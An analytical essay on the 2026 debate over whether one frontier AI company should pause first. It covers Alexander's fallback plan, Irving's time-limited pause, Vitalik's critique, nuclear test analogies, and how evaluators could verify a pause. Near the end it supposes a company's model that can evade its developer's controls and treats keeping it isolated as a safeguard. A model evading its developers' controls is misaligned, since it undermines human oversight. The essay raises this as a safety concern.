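In March, Alexander wrote that almost nobody wanted one side to pause alone, and he offered to criticize anyone who did. By the autumn he thought the idea was becoming popular, and he attacked it in a post called "Against SURA" ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who disagreed with much of the post, quotes Alexander's definition. As Alexander understood them, supporters want companies that take the danger seriously to stop regardless of what their rivals do, worried employees to quit those companies, and worried countries to restrict AI even if others keep racing. Alexander objected that they had "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

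He wanted a global pause himself, and called it Plan A. But he thought it would probably not happen, so he also wanted to protect a fallback, Plan C. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, summarizes the fallback in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026):

1. Careful companies race and widen their lead over the others as much as possible.
2. Just before AI becomes superintelligent in a really dangerous way, they agree on a pause among themselves.
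3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last possible moment before less careful companies catch up.

Under this plan, a company that stops today uses up months of its lead that it may need in the third step, when its researchers could study the kind of model they actually have to make safe. Employees who quit today will have no say in how the company does that work.

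Alexander put the overall chance of doom at 25% and thought a really good version of the fallback had a better than 90% chance of working. In an exchange that Zvi reproduces, Oliver Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect to solve the alignment problem with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Even that lead may be optimistic, because the careful companies would have it only if their closest American rivals joined the pause.

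The right moment to stop is also hard to recognize. Anthropic recognized its own acceleration about a year late, and a company that plans to stop just before the dangerous point could easily pass it without noticing.

Zvi accepted that a global pause might fail and that people should prepare for this. He also conceded that this preparation would suffer if every careful company and employee stopped. But a single pause or resignation is a much smaller step. He was unsure about its effect, though he expected reasonable versions of stopping first to help on balance even if the world never agreed to a pause.

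### A pause that ends if nobody follows

On 3 November, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replied that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea, and had admitted as much late in his post. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a better version, in which a frontier company announces that it has stopped all frontier training runs, and perhaps its small-scale capability research too. The company defines the pause to suit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition that suits everyone. It offers to strengthen this definition later with other companies and countries. Staff move to alignment and product work instead of losing their jobs, and training resumes if the others do not pause.

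A company can resume much more easily if it keeps its staff. If it had dismissed its training teams, it would need months to rebuild them, so a rival could ignore the pause and keep any advantage it gained. Teams that have only moved to product work can return quickly, and their work earns money in the meantime.

Some people worry that AI development would never restart after a pause. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that progress depends on a wave of investment that would be hard to revive once it slowed. *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026) considers the risk of a very long stop low, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. Both discuss a general stop to AI development. The worry is much weaker for one company with a date for resuming, because its rivals would still be building AI and investors would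 still be funding the work.

Stopping first could break a deadlock. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that no company wants to slow down before the others, even if they all agree that a slowdown would make AI safer. Once the leader has stopped, the company in second place can also stop without falling further behind it.

A contributor to the 2023 debate around *AI pause will likely backfire* thought a halt by one company was "not credible without assurances" and would favor the least responsible developers. Irving's time limit caps what those developers can gain, but rivals still need some way to see that the company has really stopped.

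Irving also disputed a seemingly obvious assumption behind the protesters' request, that a company would more readily promise to stop if others do than stop unconditionally. To keep the conditional promise, a company has to judge from ambiguous evidence what its rivals are doing and how they will react to its decisions, whereas a company that stops its own training only has to know about its own work. In Irving's view, companies don't tend to act on such ambiguous evidence.

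His version does not fully solve the problem, because the company must still judge whether others have followed before it resumes. But by then it has already stopped once, and its rivals have had a chance to respond. A company that waits for proof that everyone else has stopped may never stop at all.

Whether stopping first is worth the lost lead depends on how much it raises the chance of a wider pause. As an invented example, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% with a wide pause and 30% if the race continues while a careful company keeps a three-month lead. If a wide pause has a 10% chance of happening anyway, the overall risk is 28%. Now suppose the company stops for two months. If nobody follows, its lead shrinks to one month and the risk rises to 33%. Stopping then lowers the overall risk only if it raises the chance of a wide pause from 10% to more than about 22%. If the company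 stops for just two weeks and the risk when nobody follows is 31%, the chance has to rise only to about 14%. Nobody has good estimates of the real figures.

### Is it wrong to keep building, whatever others do?

Zvi argued that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop, and preferably tell everyone else to stop too, unless they have a very good reason to continue. He rejected the excuse that someone else would build it anyway. He also rejected Alexander's comparison with ordinary use of frontier models, because paying for a chatbot contributes far less to the danger than developing the next model.

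He did not treat the duty as absolute, and he accepted that costs and benefits can sometimes justify doing something wrong, as long as people admit it is wrong. His argument therefore mainly shifts the burden of proof to the employee. Someone at a careful company might still be right to stay, but would have to show that staying reduces the danger, and the existence of a careless rival would not be enough to show that.

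The argument fits badly with Irving's pause. If it is wrong to build a dangerous AI while others race, it is still wrong when the company resumes. Someone who holds strictly to this duty should want the company to stay stopped until it can continue safely. Irving's pause makes more sense to people who want a pause for its effect on rivals.

On 28 November, Vitalik objected that Alexander's fallback was effectively a race. He compared it with a post, very different in tone, in which an American entrepreneur openly called for dominance in AI. He thought the two plans "amount to basically the exact same thing", since in both the good side hurries to build powerful AI before the bad side can.

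Vitalik based his case on Alexander's earlier essays, which recommended methods that work better for people who are right, such as honest debate, over methods that work equally well for everyone, such as violence. Racing is like violence in this respect, because a careless company that believes it is careful can race just as fast as a careful one. He wanted people to behave in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Companies would all stop if each were willing to stop first, but they would race until the last moment if they all followed the fallback.

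"The exact same thing" is somewhat overstated, because the fallback, unlike ordinary racing, includes a pause. But the pause comes only at the end. Until then, rivals see a company going as fast as it can, which gives them a reason to do the same. Vitalik's test is also less helpful once a company has tried to cooperate and the others have refused, which is the situation that worries Alexander.

Alexander's reply appears at length in Pace (2026), *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. His first choice was a mutual pause that included governments, and his second was a pause among the most careful companies, though he accepted that the companies might fail to arrange one. If bargaining failed, he would not pressure the better side to surrender, just as he would not ask Ukraine to give up its defense or one nuclear power to disarm while its enemies kept their weapons.

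In one of the different comparisons Pace offered, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the government of Mexico, and a group of citizens builds its own militia to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asked whether the government, if it defeats the cartels, should reward the militia or arrest its members too.

Unlike a Ukrainian victory, a careful company's superintelligence might kill everyone. Alexander's examples work best if that company causes a small share of the total danger, and Pace's work best if it causes a large share.

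The suspension of nuclear tests is a closer parallel to a pause with an end date than any of these examples. The Soviet Union stopped testing in August 1985 and invited the United States to join it. The United States kept testing, and after several extensions the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987, still with all its weapons. An earlier suspension was followed by an agreement. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others refrained, and that August the main nuclear powers signed a treaty banning such tests, although they had been negotiating for years. Each side could detect the other's large tests from abroad. Companies have no similar way to detect each other's training runs, so a limited pause needs clear terms and someone to check that companies follow them.

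### What would the company have to announce?

Suppose company A leads B by three months and C by six. A announces that it will pause frontier development for 60 days and extend the pause if "other leading companies do the same". By day 60, each company has restrained itself in some way.

| Company | What it has done | Why it can claim to have paused | Why the others can deny it |
|---|---|---|---|
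| A | Stopped large training runs but continued small experiments | It is not training a new frontier model | Its experiments will improve the next one |
| B | Postponed its next large run but continued reinforcement learning on its present model | Its next model will be late | Its best model is still getting more capable |
| C | Continued training but delayed a release | The public has no new model to misuse | Its training never stopped |

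Each of the three companies can truthfully say that it paused and the others did not. When company A resumes, companies B and C cite this as proof that A was never serious, and another attempt at pausing becomes harder for everyone.

A clearer announcement would list the activities that will stop. A could say that it will not train any model beyond a stated amount of computing power, with reinforcement learning on existing models counted toward that limit, and will not use its best model for capability research. It would continue its products and safety research. B and C would count as following if they observed the same limits. Developers more than six months behind would not have to stop yet, so nobody could use their continued work as an excuse not to pause.

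This removes some of the freedom that makes Irving's version easy to adopt. A definition built around A's teams may make little sense at B. A could still organize its pause however it likes, as long as it judges its rivals by a simpler rule that it also meets.

The length of the pause is a compromise too. B needs time to decide and to shut down its training runs in an orderly way, but A loses ground every day. Two deadlines would help. A would resume on day 14 unless B and C had both promised to follow, and on day 60 unless outside evaluators had confirmed that they had done so. Suppose there is a 25% chance that both promise to follow and a 50% chance that they then keep their promises. The chance of a joint pause is 12.5% with or without the day-14 deadline, but adding that deadline reduces the average time A loses to failed attempts from about 53 days to 18.

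B could exploit the early deadline by staying silent and gaining two weeks on A, but a single deadline on day 60 would let it gain two months. So the offer works only on rivals that would rather stop together than gain two weeks, like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model that race only because they expect the other to race.

Competition from Chinese developers limits how long a joint American pause could last, though perhaps less than people assume. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind American companies, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow those companies so closely. It concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Chinese developers would have less to learn from if A, B and C all stopped releasing new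 models than if A stopped alone and B and C kept releasing theirs.

A can't tell from public information whether B has followed. Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that B has stopped. B normally releases a model every four months, so even if it is training at full speed, there is about a 50% chance that it will release nothing in 60 days. If companies that stop training also release nothing, 60 days of silence raises A's estimate only to 33%. Silence is even weaker evidence if B might stop training but still release a model it had finished earlier. A report that B has stopped, from an evaluator inside B who is right 95% of the time, would raise A's estimate from 20% to 83%.

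Evaluators, rather than A, should decide whether B has followed, because A benefits from finding that B hasn't. The announcement must also specify what happens if the evaluators can't tell. If A always resumes in that case, B can end the pause by keeping them out, but if A always waits, it may stay stopped while B trains in secret. A reasonable rule would treat a refusal to admit evaluators as a refusal to pause, and allow one short extension if the evaluators have access but need more time. A's lawyers may still object to the whole announcement, because inviting competitors to stop can cause antitrust trouble even if they decline.

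A can sensibly attach the deadline to extra restraint, such as holding back a training run that its own policy would allow, but not to everything it has stopped. Suppose A's new model has shown that it can evade A's controls. B's silence on day 14 does not make that model safer, so A should keep it away from its internal systems until the safeguards are ready. If A also resumes work with the unsafe model because nobody followed, its promise gives little more protection than a marginal-risk clause with a two-week delay.
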